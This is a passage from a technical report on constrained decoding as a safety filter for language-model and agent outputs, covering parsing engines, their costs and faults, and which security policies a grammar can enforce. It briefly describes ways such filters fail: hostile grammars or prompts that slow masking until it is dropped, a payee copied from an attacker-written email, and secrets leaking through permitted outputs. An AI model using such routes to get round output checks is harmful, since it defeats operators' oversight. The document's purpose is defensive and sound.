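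Compilers' lexers usually take the longest stretch of text that forms a unit, a rule known as maximal munch, so they read `++` as one increment operator rather than two plus signs. During generation, the lexer cannot tell where the longest stretch ends because the rest of the text does not exist yet. If a partial Python program ends in `or`, those letters might be the keyword `or` or the start of a name such as `ore`. Melcer and colleagues' lexer follows both possibilities and drops one when later characters rule it out.

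The end signal needs similar treatment. If a query ends in `FROM t`, the lexer may still be holding back the table name `t` in case more letters follow. The parser has not received the name, so on its own it would disallow the end signal even when the query is complete. Arjmandi's engine provisionally treats the name as complete, then checks whether the query could end there.

Maximal munch sometimes gives the wrong answer. In Java, the type `List<List<T>>` ends with two separate closing brackets, but a lexer that takes the longest match reads `>>` as the bit-shift operator. A decoder with such a lexer would forbid valid Java. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their tool, and suggest that the lexer could produce both readings and the parser could choose between them.

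Real languages also depart from their written rules. Melcer and colleagues point out that Python rejects `0or 1` because its lexer reads `0o` as the start of a base-eight number. An engine's guarantee applies to the text as the engine divides it. If the receiving program divides the text differently, it may parse the output into a structure that the grammar was meant to exclude.

### How XGrammar-2 builds its mask

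*XGrammar-2* (2026), by Li, Dong and colleagues (not the Li and Dong cited earlier), describes an open engine that uses an Earley parser to build its masks. Its predecessor, XGrammar, used a pushdown automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a stack. For ambiguous grammars, the number of states could grow exponentially.

Checking a whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so XGrammar-2 settles most tokens without the full chart. It considers each item whose dot stands before a terminal and looks only at the rest of that item's rule. If the rule can absorb the whole token, the token is accepted. If the rule ends while part of the token is left over, the token is uncertain. Any other token is rejected for that item. Three items in set 3 of the bracket example have a terminal after the dot, and the same procedure sorts the tokens as follows:

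| Item | Accepted | Uncertain | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| `S → ( S • )` | `)` | `)(`, `))` | `(`, `()`, `((` |
| `S → • ( S )` | `(`, `((` | none | `)`, `()`, `)(`, `))` |
| `S → • ( )` | `(`, `()` | none | `)`, `((`, `)(`, `))` |

The mask permits a token if at least one item accepts it, so it permits `(`, `)`, `()` and `((`. The engine then checks `)(` and `))` against the full chart and permits only `)(`. The sorting depends only on the rule and the position of the dot, so the engine can store the results and reuse them.

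XGrammar-2 also handles outputs that mix ordinary text with tool calls. The developer registers a list of tags, such as `<function=get_weather>`, each with its own grammar. The model writes without constraints until it produces a tag, and the engine then applies the matching grammar until the call is complete. The guarantee therefore covers only the calls.

The *XGrammar-2* paper tests this on BFCL-v3, a collection of tool-calling tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of calls that fitted their schemas rose from 67% to 100%. The share of correct calls rose from 59% to 81%, so almost a fifth of the calls fitted their schemas but were still wrong.

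### When the mask is only approximate

Computing an exact mask takes time, so some engines approximate it. Wrongly allowing a token affects the guarantee very differently from wrongly blocking one.

The earlier proof assumes that every token the mask allows leaves the output completable, so it fails if the mask permits an invalid token. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) describes an engine whose mask can do this. The engine works out which short sequences of terminals could come next, and looks up the tokens that fit them in a table prepared in advance. Its check stops after two terminals, as Li and colleagues noted in the parser-stack paper, so in the bracket grammar it would allow `)))` after `((`. The token's first two brackets are valid, but the third, which the check never reaches, makes the output impossible to complete.

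Ugare and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but they call their algorithm "sound" because it keeps every valid token, and "complete" under certain conditions because it then rejects every invalid one. This report defines the two terms the other way round, so a reader who wants a safety filter could easily take "sound" to mean that the algorithm rejects every invalid token.

In ordinary use, a rare invalid token causes a syntax error that the receiving program will probably catch, but a safety filter has to withstand someone looking for that rare case. Arjmandi's engine therefore never uses an approximate mask to save time. If the exact mask for a request isn't ready, that request skips a decoding step while the others continue. Arjmandi also rules out merely lowering the scores of forbidden tokens, since each could still appear.

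If a mask forbids valid tokens, the proof still holds, because any output that finishes still belongs to L(G). But the mask can make the model much less useful. For example, JSON lets the fields of an object appear in any order, but earlier exact decoders for diffusion models required one fixed order. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction, and the accuracy of the DiffusionGemma model on tool-calling tasks rose from 37% to 82%.

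Forbidding too much can also leave the decoder with no permitted token. This happened in Arjmandi's engine with a database column named `Official_ratings_(millions)`. The column was on the list of permitted names, but the engine's pattern for column names did not allow brackets, so the model could start the name but not finish it. Wrongly forbidding a token could even make an output less safe if that token began the only harmless answer, such as a command to do nothing.

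### Faults in working engines

Engines also deviate from the exact mask by accident. When Park and colleagues tested existing tools on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python, SynCode masked valid tokens in Go with all three vocabularies they tried. They suspect its limited lookahead was the cause. The original XGrammar could not compile the Java grammar, and it either crashed or looped endlessly on the other two. Unlike a crash, a wrong mask can go unnoticed for a long time because most of the output still looks right.

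Arjmandi measured silent errors by giving three engines JSON schemas together with examples of valid and invalid data. One of the three, llguidance, also uses an Earley parser. The counts come from a sample of 315 schemas:

| Engine | Schemas refused outright | Valid data rejected | Invalid data accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 79 | 0 | 68 |
| llguidance | 62 | 3 | 0 |
| XGrammar | 0 | 27 | 37 |

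GRID is Arjmandi's own engine, and its 68 wrong acceptances all come from limits on values that it ignores by design. XGrammar refused no schemas but made both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. llguidance has the best results of the three for a safety filter, because a developer whose schema is refused knows there is no guarantee, while one whose rule is ignored gets no warning.

These errors arise even if the parser is perfect, because the engine must first translate the schema into a grammar. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of support for a schema. An engine has declared coverage if it accepts the schema without an error, empirical coverage if its outputs in a test complied with the schema, and true coverage if it permits exactly the outputs that the schema permits. They could not measure true coverage, since a schema can have infinitely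 many valid outputs. They also found that the closed engines of OpenAI and Google supported fewer schemas than most open ones but complied very reliably with those they accepted, which suggests that the companies left out features they could not enforce.

Empirical coverage is weak evidence for a safety filter. Geng and colleagues had a small model answer each prompt once, always choosing its most likely token, so their test can reveal only the faults that ordinary answers trigger. The perfect score in the *XGrammar-2* paper has the same limitation. Arjmandi's invalid examples, however, test the engine directly, regardless of what a model is likely to write.

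Stored masks can introduce faults. An early version of GRID reused some masks across databases, even though they depended partly on the table and column names of the database they were first computed for, so one database's names could affect what the model was allowed to write for another. Arjmandi found the fault with randomised tests. GRID now has a second, much slower implementation of about 140 lines that tries every token in the vocabulary with the parser, and automated tests require the fast version to produce identical masks.

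## What the checks cost, and how engines reduce the cost

The simplest way to get an exact mask is to try every token in the vocabulary with the parser, as GRID's slow test version does, but this is far too slow for most uses. In the worst case, CYK and Earley's algorithm take time proportional to the cube of the text's length, and a decoder that tests tokens one by one repeats part of that work for each token. Working engines avoid most of this delay because practical grammars usually take much less time to parse than the worst case, and because an engine can do much of its work before generation starts.

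### Counting the splits

CYK fills the cell for a stretch of text by trying every point where the stretch could split in two. Each split is defined by three positions, which are the start of the stretch, the split point and the end. A text of *n* characters has *n* + 1 positions, so the chart has (*n* + 1)*n*(*n* − 1)/6 splits, the number of ways to choose three positions. For large *n* this is about *n*³/6, which gives the cubic bound. A text of 1,000 characters has 166,666,500 splits, and CYK may have to try each one for every rule with two symbols on its right-hand side.

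Earley's algorithm has the same bound. Its complete step combines a completed rule spanning *k* to *j* with an unfinished item that spans *i* to *k* and needs that rule's symbol next, so the work also depends on three positions.

A decoder has to check the text after every character, so the amount of computation depends heavily on how it reuses earlier work. The table shows the number of splits per two-symbol rule for a 1,000-character text.

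| Method | Whole text | Last character only |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the finished text once | 166,666,500 | – |
| Parse every prefix from scratch | about 41.7 billion | 166,666,500 |
| Keep the chart and extend it | 166,666,500 | 499,500 |
| Keep the chart, but test 150,000 candidates at each step | about 25 trillion | about 75 billion |

Keeping the chart saves so much because character number *t* adds only the stretches that end at *t*, which have *t*(*t* − 1)/2 splits in total. Testing each candidate token separately loses that saving. At a billion splits a second, choosing the last token would take 75 seconds for each rule, even if every candidate were only one character long. Li and colleagues report in *XGrammar-2* that Llama-3.1-8B generated 96 tokens a second in their tests, or about one every 10 milliseconds.

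The backward pass described earlier removes this factor for the grammar's own symbols. Pasti and colleagues prove that finding the answers for all next symbols takes at most four times as many operations as the single parse it is based on. The engine still has to handle the model's token vocabulary.

### How fast a general parser could be

Filling the chart resembles multiplying matrices. For a rule X → Y Z, Y's table has a 1 in row *i* and column *k* wherever Y generates the text between positions *i* and *k*, and Z has a table of the same kind. X generates the text between *i* and *j* if, for some *k*, Y's table has a 1 in row *i* and column *k* and Z's table has a 1 in row *k* and column *j*. Checking this for all *i* and *j* is Boolean matrix multiplication, which uses "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition.

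Filling the chart takes more than one such multiplication, because the entries for long stretches depend on those for shorter ones. In 1975 Leslie Valiant found a way to order the work so that most of it consists of large matrix multiplications. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) gives his bound as O(*n*^2.81), meaning at most a constant times *n*^2.81. The exponent came from Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, and better methods have since lowered it. *A Linear-time Simulation of Deterministic d-Limited Automata* (2023) gives it as 2.373, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) as at most 9/4. A membership check for a fixed grammar therefore takes O(*n*^2.25) time. This gain is theoretical, because the methods with the lowest exponents have constants too large for them to help with any text a model would write.

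Lillian Lee proved a converse in 2002, showing that a much faster parser would give a much faster way to multiply matrices. But her proof needed a grammar whose size grew at least as fast as *n*⁶, whereas a decoder's grammar stays fixed as the text grows. It also covered only parsers that report how the parts of a string fit together, not those that just answer yes or no.

Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams removed both limits in *If the Current Clique Algorithms are Optimal, so is Valiant's Parser* (2015). They used the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a given number of nodes that are all connected to one another. They convert a network of *N* nodes into a string of length roughly *N*^*k*, which belongs to one particular context-free language exactly when the network has a clique of 3*k* nodes. The string encodes all the cliques of *k* nodes, and parsing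 it determines whether three of them combine into a clique of 3*k* nodes.

The best known algorithm for finding a clique of 3*k* nodes takes time *N*^(ω*k*), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. This equals the string's length to the power ω, so a membership check with a lower exponent would beat every known clique algorithm. A check that ran in clearly less than cubic time without fast matrix multiplication would also be a breakthrough, because no known clique algorithm achieves the equivalent speed without it.

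This is evidence, not proof, because it assumes that nobody will find a better clique algorithm. In November 2026, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* and *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* disproved a similar assumption about hypergraphs, in which a single connection can join three or more nodes. Neither result covers ordinary networks, where the second paper still gives the matrix-multiplication method as the fastest. *Separations Between Submodular-Like Graph Widths*, from the same month, still relies on the assumption about algorithms that avoid fast matrix multiplication. The 2015 result therefore stands, with the lower value of ω.

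Nobody has proved that recognising the strings of any fixed context-free grammar takes more than linear time. *Pal^k Is Linear Recognizable Online* (2014) showed that a computer can recognise strings made of *k* palindromes in linear time, although palindromes had once seemed likely to provide a hard example.

Valiant's algorithm takes the whole text as input, but a decoder must finish each mask before it knows the next token. *Hardness of Dynamic Tree Edit Distance and Friends* (2025) describes a method by Dudek and Gawrychowski for online parsing, where characters arrive one at a time and the parser gives an answer for every prefix. Its running time matches that of multiplying a fixed matrix by a series of vectors, with each answer due before the next vector arrives. The standard conjecture is that this multiplication takes almost cubic time, so fast matrix multiplication may do little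 to speed up mask generation for the hardest grammars.

### The same strings at a different cost

These bounds concern the hardest grammars. The cost of an easier language still depends on how someone writes its grammar, as Alpay and Senturk showed in March 2026 with two grammars for the set of all strings of the letters `a` and `b`:

- The first has the rules S → `a` S, S → `b` S and S → ε.
- The second has the rules S → S S, S → `a` and S → `b`, and a separate start symbol that also allows the empty string.

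Both grammars generate the same strings, so both give the same mask at every step, one that permits everything. With the first grammar, a parser only has to record that it is still inside S, which takes constant time per letter. With the second, the rule S → S S can group the letters in any way, so a string of 20 letters has 1,767,263,190 parses.

Alpay and Senturk define a grammar's structural ambiguity cost as the number of new pieces of parse structure that each new symbol adds in the worst case. A compact chart can store all the parses together, but under the second grammar every split of every stretch is valid, so letter number *t* still adds *t*(*t* − 1)/2 pieces. The thousandth letter adds 499,500, the full worst-case count from the table above.

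They also prove a lower bound, but it covers only engines that keep every possible parse in a form they can list quickly, which masking doesn't require. CYK can stop as soon as it finds one valid split for a cell. With the second grammar, the first split it tries always works, so the thousandth letter takes only 999 checks. Even for engines that keep every parse, the proof assumes that the engine must write down each new split. For this grammar, an engine could store just the length of the text, since every possible split is valid and a simple loop can list them all. The bound is therefore best read as applying to engines that store ambiguity explicitly rather than to masking in general.

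The bracket grammar in the previous sections has the same weakness, since its rule S → S S can group `()()()` in two ways. The rules S → `()`, S → `(` S `)`, S → `()` S and S → `(` S `)` S generate the same strings with only one parse each. An engine could make such changes automatically, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they generate the same strings. An optimiser for a safety filter should therefore use only rewriting steps proved to keep the generated strings the same. Alpay and Senturk give one example, which replaces a symbol in a rule with each of its definitions.

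### Deterministic grammars

For many practical grammars, a parser can work without a chart. A deterministic parser keeps one stack of unfinished work and has only one possible move at each step. To match brackets, it adds a symbol to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. It rejects a closing bracket if the stack is empty.

Such a parser runs in linear time because each character adds only a limited number of symbols to the stack, and the parser can remove each symbol only once. A single character may trigger many removals, but only of symbols that earlier characters added. The best-known grammars of this kind are the LR(1) grammars, for which the stack and the next symbol always determine the parser's move. If every nonterminal can generate a string, an LR(1) parser also performs the prefix check automatically, because it never moves past a symbol that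 makes the text impossible to complete.

Earley's algorithm also runs faster on easier grammars. It takes at most quadratic time if every string has only one parse, and linear time for many deterministic grammars. Pasti and colleagues measured how its running time grows with input length *N* on an English grammar with 35,016 rules. They timed the parser on every prefix of 500 strings and fitted the curve *aN^b*. The exponent *b* was 1.99 for ordinary parsing, 2.00 for prefix parsing and 2.12 for finding every next symbol. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the time by about four, compared with eight for a cubic algorithm.

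A second grammar had about twice as many rules, 72,712, but prefix parsing with it had an exponent of only 1.18. The grammar is sparse, so far fewer of its rules could apply at any point in the text. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how parsing time grows with text length. The fitted exponents apply only to the lengths tested, and a different text could be slower.

### The overhead in a working system

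The model usually runs on a graphics processor while the engine computes the mask on the CPU, so the mask adds no delay if it is ready before the model's output is. In the *XGrammar-2* paper's tool-calling tests, constraints increased total time by at most 6%.

The same engine did much worse on harder grammars. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) tested it with three open models on JSON, XML, C++ and Bython, a variant of Python that marks blocks with braces instead of indentation. When the models handled one request at a time, XGrammar-2 made generation up to about twice as slow for C++ and seven to nine times as slow for Bython.

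Batching requests made the problem worse. A graphics processor can serve many requests together in little extra time, but the whole batch must wait for its slowest mask. The table gives the average seconds per answer for Qwen3-4B. The last column adds CFGzip, Sullivan and Koller's method for reducing the overhead.

| Task | Requests per batch | No constraint | XGrammar-2 | XGrammar-2 with CFGzip |
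|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 1 | 1.52 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| C++ | 1 | 2.48 | 5.14 | 2.55 |
| Bython | 1 | 2.34 | 19.50 | 2.72 |
| Bython | 8 | 0.45 | 97.07 | 1.40 |
| Bython | 16 | 0.45 | unfinished after 24 hours | 0.82 |

Bython was the slowest grammar and also the one where constraints helped most. The models already wrote mostly valid C++, but they had seen little or no Bython. With constraints, the share of Bython programs from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that passed their tests rose from 10.8% to 46.9%.

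### Merging interchangeable tokens

CFGzip reduces the number of tokens the engine has to check by grouping interchangeable ones. Two tokens are interchangeable if swapping one for the other, anywhere in any string, never changes whether the string belongs to the language. In the bracket language, `)(` and `)()(` are interchangeable because the second only adds a complete pair. The engine can check one token from each group and apply the result to the rest.

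No algorithm can find these classes exactly for every context-free grammar, so Sullivan and Koller use a stricter test. They convert the grammar to a form in which every rule begins with a terminal, so that a simple stack machine can read it. For each token, they list the symbols it could remove from the stack and those it would leave there. Tokens with identical lists go into the same class. The test may separate some interchangeable tokens, which wastes a little time, but it never merges tokens that behave differently. The output is therefore identical to the original engine's, including any mistakes.

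For Bython, the method reduced Qwen's 151,936 tokens to 1,999 classes in less than a second. For JSON schemas, it left about 258 classes on average. Preparing the classes for such simple grammars took more time than it saved, so the method suits large grammars that many requests share.

The class counts also show how few differences in wording a grammar can distinguish. If the grammar accepts any variable name, tokens that spell ordinary names tend to fall into the same class, whatever the names mean, so a mask has to permit or forbid them all together.

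### One check per step

The method in Li and colleagues' parser-stack paper removes the dependence on vocabulary size. It works only for deterministic grammars, where the parser's stack and the lexer's state together contain everything needed to decide which tokens are valid. Even when a token closes several brackets at once, its validity depends only on the symbols near the top of the stack.

The bracket example shows how this works. With the tokens `(`, `)`, `))` and `)(` and the end signal, four masks cover every possible output:

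| Output so far | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Empty | `(` |
| Not empty, no open brackets | `(` and the end signal |
| One open bracket | `(`, `)` and `)(` |
| Two or more open brackets | `(`, `)`, `))` and `)(` |

An engine can prepare these masks in advance and choose between them by checking the stack for up to two open brackets. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for every deterministic grammar. For each token, a finite automaton can read the stack and decide whether the token is valid. Their method builds these automata before generation and merges them into one, which finds the complete mask at each step in a single pass over the stack.

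They compared the method with other engines by feeding each engine the same correct texts, including 1,000 programs in each language, on a single processor thread. The closest competitor was llguidance. The table gives the results with the Llama 3 vocabulary, in microseconds (millionths of a second) per mask, and the time and memory the new method needs for preparation.

| Grammar | llguidance | Parser stack classification | Preparation time | Preparation memory |
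|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON schemas | 72.7 | 2.3 | 28 seconds | 3 GiB |
| Java | 1,352 | 2.4 | 8 minutes | 41 GiB |
| Go | rejected as too complex | 2.5 | 20 minutes | 88 GiB |
| SQL | 826 | 2.6 | 78 minutes | 255 GiB |

With Gemma 3, whose vocabulary is twice as large, llguidance needed 1,803 microseconds for Java, while the new method stayed at 2.3. The preparation is done once for each combination of grammar and vocabulary, and users can share the results. Someone who prepared the SQL grammar alone would recover the time spent after about 47 minutes of generation with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

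The accuracy tests are less useful than the timings for judging a safety filter. Li and colleagues tested only valid programs for Java, Go and SQL, so an engine that wrongly permitted extra tokens would still have passed. For JSON, they also tested invalid examples. The method also assumes that every stack the parser can reach has a valid continuation, so a programmer must first remove leftover rules like Command → Delete Target.

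Which engine is faster depends heavily on the test. In the parser-stack paper, llguidance was hundreds of times faster than XGrammar on both JSON schemas and Java. In the *XGrammar-2* paper, XGrammar-2 was faster than llguidance, which took over 1,000 microseconds per token on one tool-calling format. The two papers used different grammars and software versions, so neither gives a general ranking.

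### Grammars that change with each request

Long preparation is worthwhile only if many requests use the same grammar. An assistant with access to tools often needs a new grammar for each request because the permitted tools differ between users and tasks. *XGrammar-2* tested this with random sets of tools from a pool of 1,908 and found that no two requests had the same complete grammar. However, many parts of the grammars recurred. With 100 tools per request, about 80% of the parts had appeared earlier in the test.

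XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars instead of whole ones. It also postpones most of the preparation until the model reaches the relevant part, and handles long repetitions, such as a string of up to 5,000 characters, without creating a separate state for each possible length. The paper measures these changes on a large collection of JSON schemas, adding them one at a time:

| Version | Preparation (milliseconds) | Each mask (microseconds) |
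|---|---|---|
| Earley parser with stored masks | 4,960 | 46 |
| Preparation postponed until needed | 612 | 722 |
| Masks shared between grammars | 535 | 334 |
| Repetitions compressed | 5 | 126 |

Postponing the preparation until generation makes each mask take longer to compute, but the final version still needs far less time per mask than a model usually takes to produce a token. For a safety filter, fast preparation lets an operator give each user a grammar containing only the tools that user may call.

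### Grammars from untrusted parties

A customer may supply a schema designed to slow the engine down. This would be a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable by using up its time or memory. The Bython grammar was only meant to describe a programming language, yet it kept a state-of-the-art engine busy for more than 24 hours. A grammar designed to be slow could presumably do at least as much damage, and it would also delay other customers in the same batch, because a batch can't proceed until its slowest mask is ready.

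A small grammar can do harm. The rule S → S S is enough to cause trouble for an engine that stores every parse. In a JSON schema, one limit on a string's length can create thousands of states if the engine expands it in full. Preparation can also take a lot of memory, as the 255 GiB for SQL shows. A limit on schema length would catch only some of these cases, so a service also needs limits on processing time and memory.

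An operator could also accept only deterministic grammars. No algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether it is ambiguous, but software can check whether a grammar is LR(1), and parsing with an LR(1) grammar takes linear time. This restriction would exclude some legitimate grammars, and preparation could still take a lot of space. SQL needed 255 GiB even though its grammar was deterministic.

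If the service drops the mask when a request reaches its limit and lets the model continue, anyone who can make the mask slow enough to compute can switch off the filter. An attacker could do this even with a trusted grammar, by prompting the model to write text that is slow to parse. The service therefore has to pause or stop the output until it has a valid mask, as GRID does by making a late request skip a step.

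## Which safety properties a grammar can express

An exact and fast engine may still enforce the wrong policy, or one that is too weak. A policy is the set of outputs or action sequences that someone has decided to permit, and only some policies can be written as a grammar. Since the 1980s, computer security researchers have studied the closely related question of what one program can enforce on another by watching its steps. Their results apply to masks with a few changes.

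### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. They distinguish two kinds:

- A safety property, as in the first section, rules out some bad event that no continuation of the run can repair. An example is that two processes never write to the same file at once.
- A liveness property requires some good event. Every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. An example is that the program eventually terminates.

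"Defining Liveness" (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Programmers want a constrained decoder to guarantee that its output ends and is in L(G). If the end signal counts as a character, "any output that ends is in L(G)" is a safety property, because the only way to violate it is to emit the end signal after a string outside L(G), and nothing can follow the end signal to correct the violation. "The output ends" is a liveness property. A sound mask guarantees only the safety property.

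A token limit turns the liveness part into a safety property. If the output must end within 500 tokens, any violation is visible by token 500. A mask could enforce the limit by permitting a token only if some valid ending would still fit within it. An ordinary prefix check doesn't account for the limit, so *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) adds this kind of lookahead to decoding with context-free grammars.

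### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a system's steps and can only halt the system just before a violation. Firewalls and many of an operating system's access checks work like this. He showed that any policy such a monitor enforces must meet three conditions:

1. The policy judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
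2. If the policy forbids a beginning, it forbids every run that starts that way. The system might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
3. Every forbidden run becomes forbidden after finitely many steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so no monitor of this type can enforce anything else.

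Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by a monitor. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because time keeps passing even if it halts the program. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore distinguish the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In their setting, a monitor can forbid logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block each login, but it cannot ensure that a delivery follows each request within three time units.

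Basin and colleagues also give the exact conditions for a monitor to exist. Every violation must come from an action that the monitor can prevent, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite sequence of actions begins a permitted run, and the policy must permit a system that has done nothing yet. The second condition is the prefix check applied to actions instead of characters.

### What a mask adds

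Unlike these monitors, a mask restricts the model's next token instead of stopping the model, checks whether a valid completion is still possible, and can block the end-of-sequence token.

Schneider concluded that steering a program, by letting it replace a forbidden step with another, does not by itself make more policies enforceable. A decoder can enforce more policies than a halting monitor if the application discards unfinished output. The halting monitor must treat every beginning as a possible whole run, whereas the decoder can pass through `(()` on its way to `(())`, even though the policy would not accept `(()` as a final result.

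A mask can also enforce policies that are not context-free grammars. *ChopChop* (2025) defines constrained decoding for any condition on strings, given a check that an unfinished string can still be completed to meet the condition. In principle, a mask can enforce any policy that permits at least one finished string, as long as an algorithm can perform this check and also determine when the string is allowed to end.

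A guard that reads the finished output and then blocks or releases it needs only a membership check. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that could produce any string, such a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when an algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids.

Some policies have a membership check but no prefix check. One such policy requires each output to be a statement about whole numbers followed by a correct formal proof of it. A program can check a finished proof line by line, so a guard can enforce this policy exactly. But when the model has written only the statement, the prefix check must determine whether a proof exists, and no algorithm can do that for every statement. A mask for this policy must therefore either allow some dead ends or forbid some provable statements.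 Context-free grammars do not have this problem, because CYK and Earley's algorithm can perform the prefix check for all of them.

### Output that takes effect before it is finished

A grammar's advantage over a halting monitor depends on the application waiting for the complete output before acting on it. If the application carries out each action as soon as the model writes it, an unfinished sequence already has consequences.

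Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, show how much difference this makes. An edit automaton is a monitor that can hold back a program's actions, insert actions of its own, and stop the program. Everything it lets through must satisfy the policy, and it must not change the effect of a run that was already acceptable. For programs that eventually stop and may attempt any sequence of actions, they prove two results:

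- If the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before the program takes the next one, it can enforce safety properties and nothing more. Its editing powers do not help.
- If the monitor may hold actions back, it can enforce any property that an algorithm can check on a finished run. It withholds everything until the sequence so far is valid, and then releases it.

In one example, an agent in a market takes apples and pays for them, in either order. The action `take(3)` is acceptable only together with `pay(3)`, so the monitor holds back `take(3)` until the payment arrives and then releases both.

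A decoder can enforce the same policy with the rule Sale → `take(3)` `pay(3)` if the application waits for the whole output before acting. If it executes each action immediately, the grammar is not enough. The model could reach its length limit or lose its connection after `take(3)`, leaving the apples unpaid for even though the grammar still allowed a payment.

When output takes effect piece by piece, every prefix must be acceptable as a final result. The market could require payment first, which protects the seller but not the buyer. It could also replace the two actions with a single action, `buy(3)`, which the application carries out completely or not at all.

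A monitor cannot always hold actions back. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. AI agents constantly face this problem because they choose each step after reading the result of the previous tool call. The application can hold back a single call until its closing bracket arrives, so a mask can enforce its full range of properties within that call. The stricter standard applies across several calls. A long-running agent can relax it only by working in transactions, which are groups of actions that the application can withhold until the group is complete.

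### Eight policies

The table applies these distinctions to eight policies for an assistant that can send messages, read files, make payments and write code. A regular policy is one that a finite automaton can check. The last column assumes that the application executes each action as soon as the model finishes writing it.

| Policy | Type | What the engine must track | Works if actions take effect at once? |
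|---|---|---|---|
| Messages go only to approved recipients | regular | place in a list of names | yes |
| A payment is at most 500 | regular | the digits so far | yes |
| No Send after FileRead | regular | whether a read has happened | yes |
| Locks and unlocks nest properly | context-free | a stack of open locks | order only, not the final unlock |
| Payments total at most 500 | regular | the total so far | yes |
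| Code uses only declared variables | beyond context-free | the declared names | yes |
| The payee is the one in this request | regular for each request | place in one name | yes |
| A secret has no influence on the output | not a property of single outputs | no record of one output is enough | no |

A finite list of approved recipients is the easiest kind of policy for a grammar to express. It needs one rule for each address, such as Recipient → `alice@example.com`. The grammar guarantees that every recipient is on the list, but it can't detect an address that was added by mistake.

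**A payment of at most 500.** Whole numbers from 0 to 500 are also a finite set. After `50`, the only further digit the grammar allows is 0, and after `51` it allows none. The grammar must also restrict the notation. JSON accepts `9e9` for nine billion, so only limiting numbers to three characters would not enforce the maximum.

**No Send after FileRead.** Schneider draws this policy as an automaton with two states, one for before the first read and one for after it. A grammar can use one nonterminal for each state:

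- Before → `send` Before, Before → `read` After and Before → ε
- After → `read` After and After → ε

The only rule that produces `send` belongs to Before, and no rule leads back from After to Before.

**Nested locks.** A program that locks A and then B must unlock B before A. If programs can nest locks to any depth, checking this rule requires a stack, as matching several kinds of brackets does. The grammar needs one rule for each kind of lock, such as S → `lock A` S `unlock A` S, plus S → ε. A finite automaton can check nesting up to a fixed depth, but with 10 kinds of lock and a depth of up to 5 it needs 111,111 states, one for each possible stack. Basin and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system must respond to a failure by undoing its earlier actions in reverse order.

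A limit of 500 on total payments is a regular policy, because the engine needs only a counter with 501 values, from 0 to 500. However, the policy is clumsy to write as a grammar. With one nonterminal for each total and one rule for each payment that still fits, it takes 125,250 rules for whole amounts and about 1.25 billion if payments can include cents. A program can enforce the same limit by storing the total in a single variable. It can also include payments from earlier outputs in that total, which a grammar for the current output cannot do.

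A context-free grammar can't, in general, require that every variable be declared before it is used. Names can have any length, and a stack returns the characters of an earlier name in reverse order, so the grammar can't check that the name in use matches it. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) rejects finite and pushdown automata as too weak for this kind of context-dependent checking. A mask can still enforce the rule if the engine tracks declared names and allows only those, as the system by Hua and colleagues does.

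An application may need to ensure that a payment names the payee given in the request. A single grammar for all requests would have to compare the two names, which is the same problem as with variables. The application can avoid this by building a new grammar for each request. If the payee is Hill Ltd, the grammar allows only that name in the payee field. The application must get the name from a source it trusts. If it copies the name from an email that an attacker wrote, the mask will force the model to output the payee the attacker chose.

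**No influence from a secret.** Suppose the grammar allows both `yes` and `no`, and the model knows a secret that is either 0 or 1. A model that writes `yes` exactly when the secret is 1 passes the grammar check but reveals the secret. Schneider explains that whether information flows in one run depends on what would have happened in other runs. A policy that forbids any influence from the secret therefore fails his first condition, and no check on single outputs can enforce exactly that policy.

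A filter that removes outputs can never break a safety property, but it can break this last policy by creating a flow of information where there was none. For example, if a grammar built from confidential data allows only names on a secret client list in the recipient field, every message reveals a client.

### Proving that a grammar obeys a policy

Developers usually write a grammar to describe a format, while someone else may write the security policy. If the policy is regular, an operator can prove before deployment that the grammar permits nothing the policy forbids. The forbidden strings form another regular language, the policy's complement. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a deterministic automaton for the policy gives an automaton for the complement, provided the original has a transition for every character from every state. The grammar satisfies the policy exactly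 when it generates no string in the complement, which the intersection algorithm in the section on CYK can decide.

The automaton for the Send policy needs three states. It starts in Clear, moves to Read after the first file read, and moves to Bad if a send follows. Its complement accepts only in Bad.

| State | After `send` | After `read` |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Read |
| Read | Bad | Read |
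| Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose a developer's grammar describes an assistant that sends some requests and then reads one answer file for each:

- Task → `send` `read`
- Task → `send` Task `read`

This grammar generates any number of sends followed by the same number of reads. The algorithm works out which states a Task can lead to from each starting state:

1. By the first rule, a Task leads from Clear to Read, from Read to Bad, and from Bad to Bad.
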